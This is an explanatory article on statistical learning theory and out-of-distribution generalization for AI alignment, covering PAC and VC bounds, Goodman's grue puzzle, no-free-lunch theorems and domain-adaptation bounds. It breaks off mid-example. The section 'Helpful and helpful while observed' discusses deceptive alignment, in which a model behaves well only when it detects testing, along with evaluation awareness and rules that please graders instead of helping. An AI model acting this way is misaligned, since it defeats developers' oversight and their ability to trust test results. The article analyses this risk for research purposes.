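# Learning Theory and Out-of-Distribution Generalization in AI Alignment

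## What learning theory guarantees, and what alignment asks of it

To train a machine learning system, someone collects inputs labeled with the correct answers, and an algorithm searches for a rule that fits them. The system then applies that rule to inputs nobody has labeled. Statistical learning theory uses mathematics to study when this works, including how many examples are enough, for what kinds of rule, and with what risk of failure.

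The classical theorems of learning theory assume that a rule learned from examples will be judged on inputs from the same source as those examples, with the same frequencies. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means being right when that assumption fails. The assumption matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because developers train and test a system on some situations and then release it into others.

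### The setting

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates the problem with the concept of a man of "medium build". Suppose the true definition is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner is given only the heights and weights of randomly chosen men, each labeled as medium build or not. On a chart of height against weight, the true concept is a rectangle, and the learner's task is to find a rectangle close to it.

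The standard terms apply to this example as follows. The training distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which the men on the list come. The test distribution, D′, is the distribution of men to whom someone later applies the learned rule. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from, which here is all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. A rule is consistent if it agrees with every label in the training sample. The error of a rule h on a distribution is the probability that h disagrees with the true rule f on an input drawn from that distribution. Classical theory assumes that D′ is the same as D, so papers usually write only D.

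The setup has two more assumptions: the examples are independent draws from D, and H contains a rule with no error. Theorists call the second assumption realizability. It holds in the rectangle example because the true concept is itself a rectangle.

### A bound for finitely many rules

A random sample cannot guarantee that a learner finds a perfect rule. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a visitor to an island where 70 percent of the papayas are tasty, who happens to try only bad ones. Even a representative sample will miss some rare detail. Any guarantee must therefore allow for some error in the rule, ε, and some chance that the sample is misleading, δ. A rule learned within these limits is "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name.

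For a finite class and a realizable problem, the PAC guarantee reads as follows. If the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that is consistent with the sample has error at most ε. The proof is short enough to give whole.

1. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε, and fix one bad rule. A single training example fails to expose it with probability at most 1 − ε.
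2. The examples are independent, so all m of them fail to expose it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances (the union bound). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any bad rule survives the sample is at most |H| e^(−εm).
4. Require this to be at most δ and solve for m.

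With 2^20 rules (about a million) and ε and δ both set to 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86, ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and the bound requires 1,847 examples. Any particular bad rule then has less than one chance in a hundred million of fitting every example, so the chance that any of the million bad rules does so is under 1 percent. Squaring the number of rules, to 2^40, raises the requirement only to 3,234, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. The permitted 1 percent of error may fall anywhere, including on the inputs that matter most to the user.

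The theorem guarantees that all consistent rules perform well at once, but only on D. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of them the algorithm returns.

The two-part guarantee goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which also required the learner to finish in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps. One of his algorithms shows how simple a successful learner can be. It learns a rule made of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of at most k yes-or-no features or their negations. The learner starts with every possible condition of this kind, sees only positive examples, and removes any condition that an example violates. The conditions left after enough examples form the learned rule. This rule may still be too strict, but it never accepts something it should reject, because the learner never removes a true condition.

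### Infinitely many rules

There are infinitely many rectangles, so ln|H| is infinite and gives no bound for the medium-build problem. Blumer and colleagues instead analyze a learner that predicts with the smallest rectangle enclosing all its positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so every mistake falls in the margin between them. The proof marks a strip inside each of the four sides of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man in each strip, the margin has probability at most ε. The chance that all m men miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m. By the union bound over the four strips, a sample of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) is enough, which is 2,397 men at the same 1 percent settings.

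That argument applies only to rectangles. The general argument replaces the number of rules with a measure of how flexibly the class can label points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling them 0 or 1, some rule in the class produces that labeling. The measure, called the VC dimension after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

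Intervals on a line are a simple example. Each interval gives a rule that labels a number 1 if it lies inside the interval and 0 otherwise. For any two points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each point some interval contains it alone. Intervals can produce all four labelings, so they shatter the pair. They cannot shatter three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2. It is 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, n + 1 for half-spaces in n dimensions, and infinite for unions of any finite number of intervals.

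Blumer and colleagues proved, under a mild technical condition, that a class is learnable in this distribution-free sense exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. In that case a sample of

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

is enough for every consistent rule in the class to have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The generality costs something. For rectangles the formula asks for about 33,100 examples where the direct argument needed 2,397. In other cases it is the better tool. For linear separators on n binary features, counting rules gives a sample size that grows with n², while the VC bound grows with n.

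No theorem that covers all learners could improve much on the upper bound. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that distribution-free learning requires on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε examples, which matches the upper bound except for a factor of ln(1/ε) on the second term.

Blumer and colleagues show why some such lower limit must exist. They take d points that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and look at the points the sample missed. At each missed point, exactly half of the rules consistent with the sample answer 1 and half answer 0, so whatever the learner outputs is wrong for half of them. Labels at some points of a shattered set therefore carry no information about labels at the others. Only a restriction on the class can connect them, and someone has to choose that restriction before seeing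 the data. This restriction is one form of inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit.

All of this assumed realizability, which often fails in practice. If two papayas of the same color and softness taste different, no rule based on color and softness is perfect. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires only that the learner's error rate come within ε of that of the best rule in H. If the best rule errs on 30 percent of inputs, a learner that errs on 31 percent meets the standard for ε = 0.01. Agnostic learning also needs more data. In the bounds used in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), the sample size grows with 1/ε², compared with roughly 1/ε in the realizable case.

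### The line that needs a single distribution

These theorems guarantee that, for every distribution D, a sample from D yields a rule with low error on D, but not that the rule will have low error on a different distribution D′.

The place where the proof uses this is its first step. Written out, for one bad rule h and one training example x:

Pr[h(x) = f(x)] = 1 − error of h on D ≤ 1 − ε.

The equality holds because x is drawn from D, and the inequality holds because a "bad" rule is one whose error on D exceeds ε. Now suppose we care about D′ and call a rule bad when its error on D′ exceeds ε. The equality still holds, but the inequality no longer follows, because a bad rule h could have any error on D, including zero. If that error is zero, h survives m training examples with probability 1 for any m, so collecting more data from D does not help rule it out.

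Suppose, in the rectangle example, that the men on the training list are all jockeys, and that men of medium build taller than 5'10" make up 0.1 percent of them. A learned rectangle that stops at 5'10" is an excellent rule for jockeys, but it is wrong about at least 40 percent of a rowing club where 40 percent of the members are of medium build and taller than 5'10". This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the guarantee never covered the rowers. As long as the true rule is also a rectangle, the learned one lies inside it, so its "yes" answers are right for both jockeys and rowers, and only its "no" answers may be wrong.

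Aaronson and colleagues point out that the classical proof needs only a lower limit on a bad rule's training error. The VC bound depends on this limit in the same way as the finite bound. If a rule with error above ε on D′ must have an error of at least some smaller amount on D, that amount can replace ε and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The remaining task is to find believable conditions under which this holds.

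Valiant knew about the restriction in 1984 and considered it a strength. In his closing remarks, he imagines a robot that teaches other robots to recognize elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots have to agree on nearly all natural inputs, but their "behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant", he wrote, and he suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations might be meaningless. Ignoring unnatural inputs was a very good way to make learning tractable, because the learner doesn't have to describe all possible worlds. It also meant that the founding paper deliberately set aside the OOD question.

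### Large networks, and the alignment question

Even when D′ equals D, the classical bounds work poorly for modern neural networks, which typically have far more adjustable parameters than training examples. The bounds then become vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as having an upper limit on the error that is larger than the largest possible error. For example, if the class contains all rules that a program of up to a billion bits can express, then with a million examples the finite-class formula caps the error rate at about 693, though no error rate can exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports the same problem for large language models and attributes it largely to their very large number of parameters.

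This gap is separate from the OOD one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes them, noting that worst-case bounds do not explain why large networks generalize on natural data and do not address distribution shift. A better theory of large networks might replace ln|H| with a much smaller quantity that reflects what training does, but its bound would still be on error under D unless someone changed that too.

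The alignment question concerns D′. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson describes a model that said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest and would never assist in building biological weapons. The model may keep acting that way after release, or it may have given those answers because it could tell it was being tested. "Do what the developers intend" and "do what the developers intend while they are testing" are two rules that agree on every input in the tests, and both have zero error on D. A PAC bound guarantees that either rule will probably have low error in further situations like the tests, but it guarantees nothing about situations unlike them. Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle, known as "grue", since the 1940s.

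## The grue puzzle as a problem for learning algorithms

Nelson Goodman first posed the puzzle in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Philosophers already knew that a pattern can continue in more than one way. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) cites Hume's remark that bread has always nourished us but need not do so tomorrow. Goodman added an argument that no account of induction can choose between the continuations, because it must support them equally.

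### Goodman's argument

The argument uses two invented words, "grue" and "bleen", defined relative to some future time t. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The definition of "bleen" swaps the two colors. Aaronson and colleagues use a simpler version, in which grue means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. In Goodman's version nothing has to change color, since a stone that stays buried until after t is grue if it was blue all along.

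The argument then runs as follows.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. Observed cases of a generalization support it. Philosophers call this rule enumerative induction.
4. The same emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
5. The two generalizations disagree about every emerald that people first examine after t. One implies that it will be green and the other that it will be blue.

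The obvious objection to step 3 is that the rule may work only for words whose definitions don't mention a date, which would exclude grue. Goodman answers with a symmetry argument. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic color words would have to define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so for them the definition of green would mention a date.

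Norton explains why this answer is hard to escape. If we swap green with grue and blue with bleen throughout, each pair of definitions turns into the other pair. So for any formal virtue green has in our language, grue has a counterpart in the language of grue speakers. Saying that green emeralds stay the same color after t doesn't help, because grue speakers have their own word for "same", and by their standard grue emeralds stay the same.

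### Cats, dogs and a red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues restate the puzzle as a problem in image classification. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. Someone then gives it a photo in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network might have learned x, or it might have learned x XOR y, which equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

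| Photo | x | y | Answer of rule "x" | Answer of rule "x XOR y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | dog | cat |

The rules agree on the first two rows, which are the only ones in the training data, and disagree on the last two. The grue hypothesis has the same form, with y marking whether an emerald is examined before or after t.

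Suppose we fix everything that appears in the classical theory: the hypothesis class contains just these two rules, the training distribution has only red pixels, the test distribution has only yellow ones, and the sample is a particular set of photos. A learner goes down a list of the rules and returns the first one that fits the sample. It makes no errors on the test distribution if x comes first on the list, but gets every test photo wrong if x XOR y comes first. The finite-class bound requires only 530 photos at the 1 percent settings used earlier, and the learner satisfies its guarantee with either order, since both rules have zero error on the training distribution. The test error depends on the order of the list, which does not appear in the bound.

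The symmetry argument also applies to a preference for simpler rules, because the learner has to measure simplicity in some vocabulary. Suppose one learner receives x and y as inputs, and another receives y and z, where z is x XOR y. The two encodings carry the same information, since z XOR y gives back x. If both learners use as few inputs as possible, the first returns x and the second returns z, which is the rule that fails on yellow pixels. A preference for rules with short descriptions depends on the choice of language in the same way. Sparsity, the answer that Aaronson and colleagues favor, assumes that the learner receives the world already divided into distinguished features.

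They say nobody seriously expects a real network to confuse cats with dogs because of one pixel, but they object that the theory of the 1980s can't explain why the network succeeds. Engineers usually test a trained model on data they held back, but this doesn't explain it either, because photos held back from the same collection also have the red pixel.

### Attempts to break the symmetry

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the same evidence, the better one uses words that people have used more often in past predictions. We have made many predictions about green things and none about grue things, so the green hypothesis is better. The people who grew up with grue would have the opposite record, so by the same rule they should expect blue emeralds, and Goodman accepted this consequence. Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*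 that Goodman thought Hume's problem of justifying induction had no answer and needed none. He aimed to describe which inferences count as valid in our practice.

Entrenchment is not enough to predict what a machine will do after release. An untrained algorithm has no history of predictions. Its designers can build in human habits of prediction by choosing its input features, and a language model may absorb some of these habits from human writing, in which people often make predictions about green things. In those cases, entrenchment describes where the learner's bias comes from, but it does not guarantee that the bias will suit new situations.

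In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) looked to biology for the source of the preference. He connected the puzzle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds, meaning groups of things that really belong together. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such prior sense of which qualities are alike, he argues, "we could never acquire a habit" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*), because every new stimulus would be equally similar to every old one. He credits natural selection for this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature (reprinted in *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Science later replaces it with more objective standards.

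Natural selection is a good explanation of why animals have inductive biases at all, but it doesn't defeat the symmetry argument, because it works only on past environments. A creature whose sense of similarity was going to switch at time t would have survived just as well up to t as one whose sense of similarity was going to stay the same. Neural network training has the same limitation, since it can reject only rules that do badly on the training data.

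The philosopher David Lewis located the difference between green and grue in the world instead of in the learner. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, that natural properties mark real resemblances, and that green is much more natural than grue. On this view, grue speakers are wrong about which of their words are basic. If Lewis is right, metaphysics breaks the symmetry between green and grue, but a learner still has to find out which properties are natural or have a designer who built in a preference for them. A network that received z in place of x would still generalize wrongly.

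Norton challenges the symmetry between green and grue by comparing it to physics, where two descriptions that translate perfectly into each other often state the same facts. In Newton's theory, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the mathematical field but not how anything moves, because only differences in potential affect motion. Norton argues that the same could be true of green and grue if someone translated all of science into grue-like terms. The two descriptions would either state the same facts or differ in some fact that nobody could express. In either case, no account of induction should have to choose between them. In ordinary cases the symmetry is imperfect, so an account of induction can use further facts. Goodman's argument then defeats only accounts that can't use those facts, such as plain enumerative induction.

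This seems right about emeralds, since people know a good deal about minerals and light, and none of it gives a role to t. It helps less with a learning algorithm, which can use only the facts that its data and design supply. The two pixel rules differ in more than wording, since they give different answers for a yellow-pixel photo. Some facts also favor x, such as that the color of one background pixel has nothing to do with which animal is in the picture. The person who collected the photos knows this, but the algorithm benefits from it only if its training data or structure also leads it toward x.

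The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is an empirical version of the claim that the world breaks the symmetry. It holds that the details of most physical systems matter little at a distance, and that a small summary captures what does matter. If so, many different learners should arrive at roughly the same summaries, and these should be close to the concepts people use. A capable network would then have a concept of "cat" and would not need "cat XOR pixel" as a basic concept.

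The hypothesis could be false for very capable systems. Suppose a model represents the world in terms of quantum fields, and its developers train it to reproduce a philosopher's moral judgments. It might do so by predicting the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher sits. Once the philosopher leaves, this rule produces nothing like moral judgment. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only covers which concepts a system will have, and a system can combine two natural concepts into a grue-like rule.

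### The no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists reached a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare all possible learning algorithms over all possible situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and each time guesses beforehand, based on the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms, including one that always predicts that a streak will end.

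For any of these algorithms, exactly one history produces each pattern of right and wrong guesses. The algorithm therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, so learning from past breakfasts is no better than ignoring them.

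The same counting works for classification. Suppose three yes-or-no features (temperature, color and smell) determine whether a bowl is tasty, so that there are eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tried six. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one labeling, exactly one right under two labelings, and both wrong under the remaining one.

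Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to scientists. Two scientists who choose in different ways among the same set of favorite algorithms are two learning algorithms, so the No Free Lunch theorems give no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

The weak point in Wolpert's conclusion is that it averages over every possible labeling. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that giving all labelings the same probability amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, since the next bowl is a coin toss however many the learner has tried. They see no reason to accept that assumption, and they draw a weaker conclusion that doesn't need it. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. They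 also connect this to Goodman, who tried to say which ways of extending a pattern are legitimate, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems apply to all of them.

Their main reply is that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimization, for example, returns whichever rule in the class makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. For a finite class H and n examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

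√( ln|H| / (2n) ).

With about a million rules and 10,000 examples, the algorithm that returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples has an error rate within 2.6 percentage points of the best rule in the class. The opposite algorithm, which returns the rule with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst rule. It would be odd to call the two algorithms equally justified. The no-free-lunch theorems show that the class might be a bad choice, but they don't invalidate the guarantee that the first algorithm does nearly as well as the class allows.

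The reply succeeds against Wolpert's claim but doesn't solve the grue puzzle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the guarantee depends on independent draws from a single distribution and doesn't extend much further. In the cat example, x and x XOR y both make no mistakes on the sample, so empirical risk minimization chooses between them arbitrarily. We could remove x XOR y from the class, but that decision would need its own justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that in deep learning it is difficult to separate the method from the model, so there may be no explicit choice of class to justify.

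Hume thought that all inductive reasoning depends on one assumption, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober answered that each inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can need different ones. This doesn't solve Hume's problem, because the justification still has to stop somewhere, but it does narrow the task for AI alignment. Developers need a believable reason why one system, trained in one particular way, won't have learned a rule that changes when testing ends, and they can give one without showing that the universe is suited to learning in general.

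### "Helpful" and "helpful while observed"

In his talk slides *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) lists deceptive alignment among the biggest worries about AI. A deceptively aligned system has other aims but behaves well during training because it is aware that it is being trained. Aaronson presents grue as a "much simpler scenario" that is already beyond the learning theory of the 1980s.

The two rules described earlier, always doing what the developers intend and doing it only during testing, differ in the same way as the pixel rules. Let y be 0 when someone is observing the system and 1 when nobody is. "Be helpful" ignores y, while "be helpful while observed" depends on it. People can grade only behavior they see, so y = 0 in every graded example. Goodman's original definition of grue fits this case even better than the version with a date, because it depends on whether anyone has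 examined the object.

Anyone worried about the red pixel can take photos with a yellow one, but nobody can examine, before t, an emerald that nobody examines before t. Developers can grade conduct that seems unobserved to the system, because the system can respond only to signs of observation that it can detect. They can disguise a test as ordinary use, or read the records of ordinary use afterwards. If the disguise works, the resulting examples can separate the two rules, though a stricter rule, such as "be helpful unless it is certain that nobody will check", would still fit them. How well the disguise works depends on the system's evaluation awareness, its ability to tell that it is being tested, which researchers now try to measure.

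The analogy is weakest in its choice of switch. The date t is arbitrary, and nothing else about emeralds depends on it, so a learner gains nothing by tracking it, which is why almost everyone finds grue absurd. Being observed, however, has consequences. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and human writing often describes people who act differently when they think they are alone. A system that learns from that writing will probably acquire the concept, and a system whose training rewards depend on human graders may increase its reward by using it. The replies to Goodman are therefore less reassuring here, because "observed" is an entrenched word, animals have long had reason to notice when others are watching them, and the concept looks like a good candidate for a natural abstraction.

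The rule "do what the graders will approve of" may fit the training data better than "be helpful", because graders sometimes mistakenly approve of an answer that only looks helpful. More data of the same kind would then favor the wrong rule, whereas grue never fits the observed data better than green.

Other differences are more encouraging. Grue specifies exactly what happens after t, while "helpful while observed" leaves open what the system does the rest of the time. Training gives the system a lot of practice at being helpful and no direct reward for behaving differently when it seems to be unobserved, so being helpful in both cases may be the easiest thing for it to learn. A model may also recognize a test without changing its behavior in response. Evidence that a model can recognize tests makes a grue-like rule more plausible, but showing that the model follows one requires evidence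 that its behavior changes when it believes the test is over.

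## Guarantees based on similarity between training and test distributions

One way to extend the classical guarantee is to assume that the test distribution D′ resembles the training distribution D. Most of the theory built on this assumption belongs to domain adaptation, which studies learners that get labeled examples from one source and have to do well on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email and then has to work for a new user. People mostly agree about what counts as spam but receive different email.

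### The discrepancy bound

Their main bound has three terms. For every rule h in the hypothesis class H,

error of h on D′ ≤ error of h on D + ½ d(D, D′) + λ.

The error on D is the quantity that classical theory already controls.

The discrepancy, d(D, D′), measures the difference between the two distributions by how often rules in H disagree with each other. Two rules may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other. The discrepancy is twice the largest such gap in frequency across all pairs of rules in H, so it lies between 0 and 2.

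The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on D and D′ that any single rule in H achieves. It is small only if at least one rule in H has low error on both distributions.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2 percent of the old users' email, half the discrepancy is 5 percentage points, and another filter in the class misclassifies 1 percent of the old users' email and 2 percent of the new user's. Then λ is 3 percent, and the first filter misclassifies at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 percent of the new user's email.

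The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves the best joint error.

1. On D′, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Its error there is at most the error of h* on D′ plus the frequency of disagreement on D′.
2. By the definition of discrepancy, h and h* disagree on D′ at most ½ d(D, D′) more often than they do on D.
3. On D, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the frequency of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors on D.
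4. Adding these up leaves the error of h on D, half the discrepancy, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

The same paper also proves a cruder bound that compares D and D′ on every possible event. Nobody can estimate that comparison accurately from a finite sample, and it counts differences that could not cause any rule in H to make an error. The discrepancy avoids both problems, and we can estimate it from unlabeled inputs alone, for example by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from D or D′. The better the classifier does, the further apart the distributions are.

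The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For the rectangles in the medium-build example, with δ = 0.01, the allowance for sampling error adds about 13 percentage points to the bound with 100,000 unlabeled inputs from each distribution, and about 4 points with a million from each. Measuring λ requires correct labels from D′, so it can't be done with unlabeled data alone.

In the cat-and-dog example, the rules x and x XOR y agree on all the red-pixel training photos and disagree on all the yellow-pixel test photos, so half the discrepancy is 1, the highest possible value. The training error is 0, and so is λ, because x is right everywhere. The bound therefore limits the test error only to 100 percent, which is uninformative, even though the task is easy. Aaronson and colleagues object that the condition for a useful bound is "overly strong" and almost never holds in cases that matter in practice.

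A better proof would not tighten this bound, because the bound covers every rule in H, and one of those rules, x XOR y, gets every test photo wrong. A tighter guarantee has to use a smaller class or take into account which rule the learner picked.

The same thing happens with "be helpful" and "be helpful while observed". Suppose a model flags 90 percent of real inputs as real but also mistakenly flags 10 percent of tests, and H includes a rule that is helpful except on flagged inputs. This rule disagrees with "be helpful" on 90 percent of real inputs and 10 percent of tests. Half the discrepancy is then at least 0.8, so the bound can't guarantee an error rate below 80 percent, however well the model did in testing. To get a useful guarantee this way, developers would have to make tests so realistic that the gap between the two disagreement rates shrinks to a few percentage points for every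 pair of rules the network could represent.

### The weight ratio

The discrepancy bound adds the same penalty however much training data there is. This seems too pessimistic when a situation is common at test time but merely rare in training, because a large enough training sample will include it. The weight ratio captures this. For a threshold ε, it is

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E] over all events E with Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε.

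An event here is any set of inputs. The ratio is never above 1, since the set of all inputs has probability 1 under both distributions. It is also asymmetric, because situations that are common in training and rare at test time do harm only by taking up room in the sample.

Aaronson and colleagues take this definition from a 2012 paper on domain adaptation and use it to generalize the classical VC bound. They assume that the true rule f is in H and that ρ(ε) is above zero. Then, for some constant C, a sample of

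m ≥ (C · VCdim(H) / (ε ρ(ε))) · log(1 / (δ ε ρ(ε)))

training examples is enough for every consistent rule to have error at most ε on D′, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof repairs the step of the classical argument that fails when the distributions differ.

1. Let h be a rule whose error on D′ is at least ε, and let E be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. Then Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε.
2. E is therefore one of the events that the weight ratio covers, so Pr_D[E] ≥ ρ(ε) · Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε ρ(ε).
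3. But Pr_D[E] is the error of h on the training distribution. Every rule that is bad on D′ thus has an error of at least ε ρ(ε) on D.
4. This is the lower limit that the classical proof needs, so ε ρ(ε) can take the place of ε.

Suppose the worst event has probability 0.10 at test time and 0.001 in training, which makes the ratio 0.01. With a million rules, ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound requires 185 examples when D′ equals D. Here it requires 18,469, about 100 times as many. In the VC version the logarithm also grows, so the factor is about 167. More examples are needed because a training sample of 185 would contain no instance of the event 83 percent of the time, and a rule that is wrong only on that event would then fit the whole sample. If the event never occurs in training, the ratio is 0, the required sample is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is true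 of the yellow pixel and, according to Aaronson and colleagues, of most of the OOD generalization that people care about.

The threshold ε keeps a small share of new inputs from making the bound useless. Suppose 99.9 percent of deployment looks exactly like training and 0.1 percent is entirely new. With ε = 0.01 the ratio is still about 0.90, because any event with a deployment probability of at least 0.01 must consist mostly of familiar inputs. However, the rule may be wrong about everything in the new 0.1 percent. If a mistake on those inputs would be a disaster, ε has to be 0.001 or lower, which makes the ratio 0.

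For alignment training, the weight ratio sets a clearer target than the discrepancy. Developers need graded examples of every kind of situation that makes up a noticeable share of use, even if those examples are rare in training, but they don't have to make tests indistinguishable from use. They can get such examples for much ordinary misuse and for unusual requests, but not for situations in which the system has a real opportunity to cause serious harm unobserved. They can simulate such an opportunity, but if the system can recognize the simulation, a real opportunity is a different event, and its probability in training is still zero.

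### What no learner can do

One might hope that a smarter algorithm could get by with weaker assumptions, for example by studying unlabeled inputs from D′ before it chooses a rule. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine this hope. Their learner gets labeled examples from D and unlabeled ones from D′, and they consider three assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** the correct label for any given input is the same under D and D′, so only the frequencies of inputs change.
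- **Small discrepancy** between D and D′.
- **Small best joint error:** some rule in H does well on both.

The bound above shows that small discrepancy and small best joint error are enough together. The paper proves that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. If we assume only covariate shift and one of these conditions, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there are distributions and a labeling that satisfy the assumptions but give the algorithm a test error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

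The construction for covariate shift with small discrepancy uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. Training inputs come only from the odd-numbered points, which all have the label 0, and test inputs come only from the even-numbered points. The rules in H are thresholds, which output 1 below some number and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, and the counts of odd- and even-numbered points in any interval differ by at most one, so half the discrepancy is at most 0.001. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point appears in both distributions.

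In one possible world the even points all have the label 0, and in another they all have the label 1. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and any answer that is right about an even point in one is wrong in the other. The learner's error rates on even points in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. This is the grue puzzle again, with odd and even points in place of emeralds examined before and after t.

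The other theorem uses a similar trick and builds on a pair of examples about reweighting, a popular method that gives extra weight to the training examples most like the test inputs. Suppose the learner chooses a threshold and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold with the fewest training errors is 0.7, which gets every test input wrong. Reweighting makes the learner focus on the training examples between 0.9 and 1 and move the threshold to 1, which gets every test input right. But if the test inputs have the label 0 instead, reweighting turns a perfect rule into one that is always wrong. The learner receives the same data in both cases. The flipped labels violate covariate shift, the assumption that inputs are labeled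 the same way in training and testing, so the proof of the theorem restores it by alternating training and test points between 0.9 and 1.

These theorems are relevant to alignment because two of their assumptions, covariate shift and small best joint error, seem the most believable there. Covariate shift is plausible because whether an action is acceptable does not normally depend on whether the situation arises in testing or in use. Small best joint error is plausible because a large network can probably represent a rule that behaves well in both. But developers do not have small discrepancy, and the theorems show that the other two assumptions are not enough without it.

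This is still a worst-case result. It shows that some pair of distributions defeats every learner, not that typical pairs do, and the paper notes that people, animals and machines clearly do learn in new domains in practice. For example, a learner that happens to prefer x to x XOR y succeeds on the yellow-pixel photos even though the discrepancy is maximal. The theorems also don't cover learners that get some labeled examples from D′, or other assumptions about how the distributions are related. The paper treats finding assumptions that experts could judge as the main open problem.

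Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with very strong assumptions, and a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the test distribution, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabeled test inputs, while the number of labeled examples stays at what the class usually requires. This would suit AI developers, who have plenty of records of real use but few reliable judgments of it.

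### Invariance across several environments

The results so far treat the training data as a single distribution, but it often comes from several sources, and the differences between them can help show which patterns are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels using photos in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts. The network learns to recognize the landscape and misclassifies cows at the beach. But suppose 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90 percent in another. This difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies by place, unlike the link between cows and their shape. Engineers usually shuffle the photos from all sources together, which discards this information.

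A small numerical example shows how much damage an unstable link can do. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and let X₂ be an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1,

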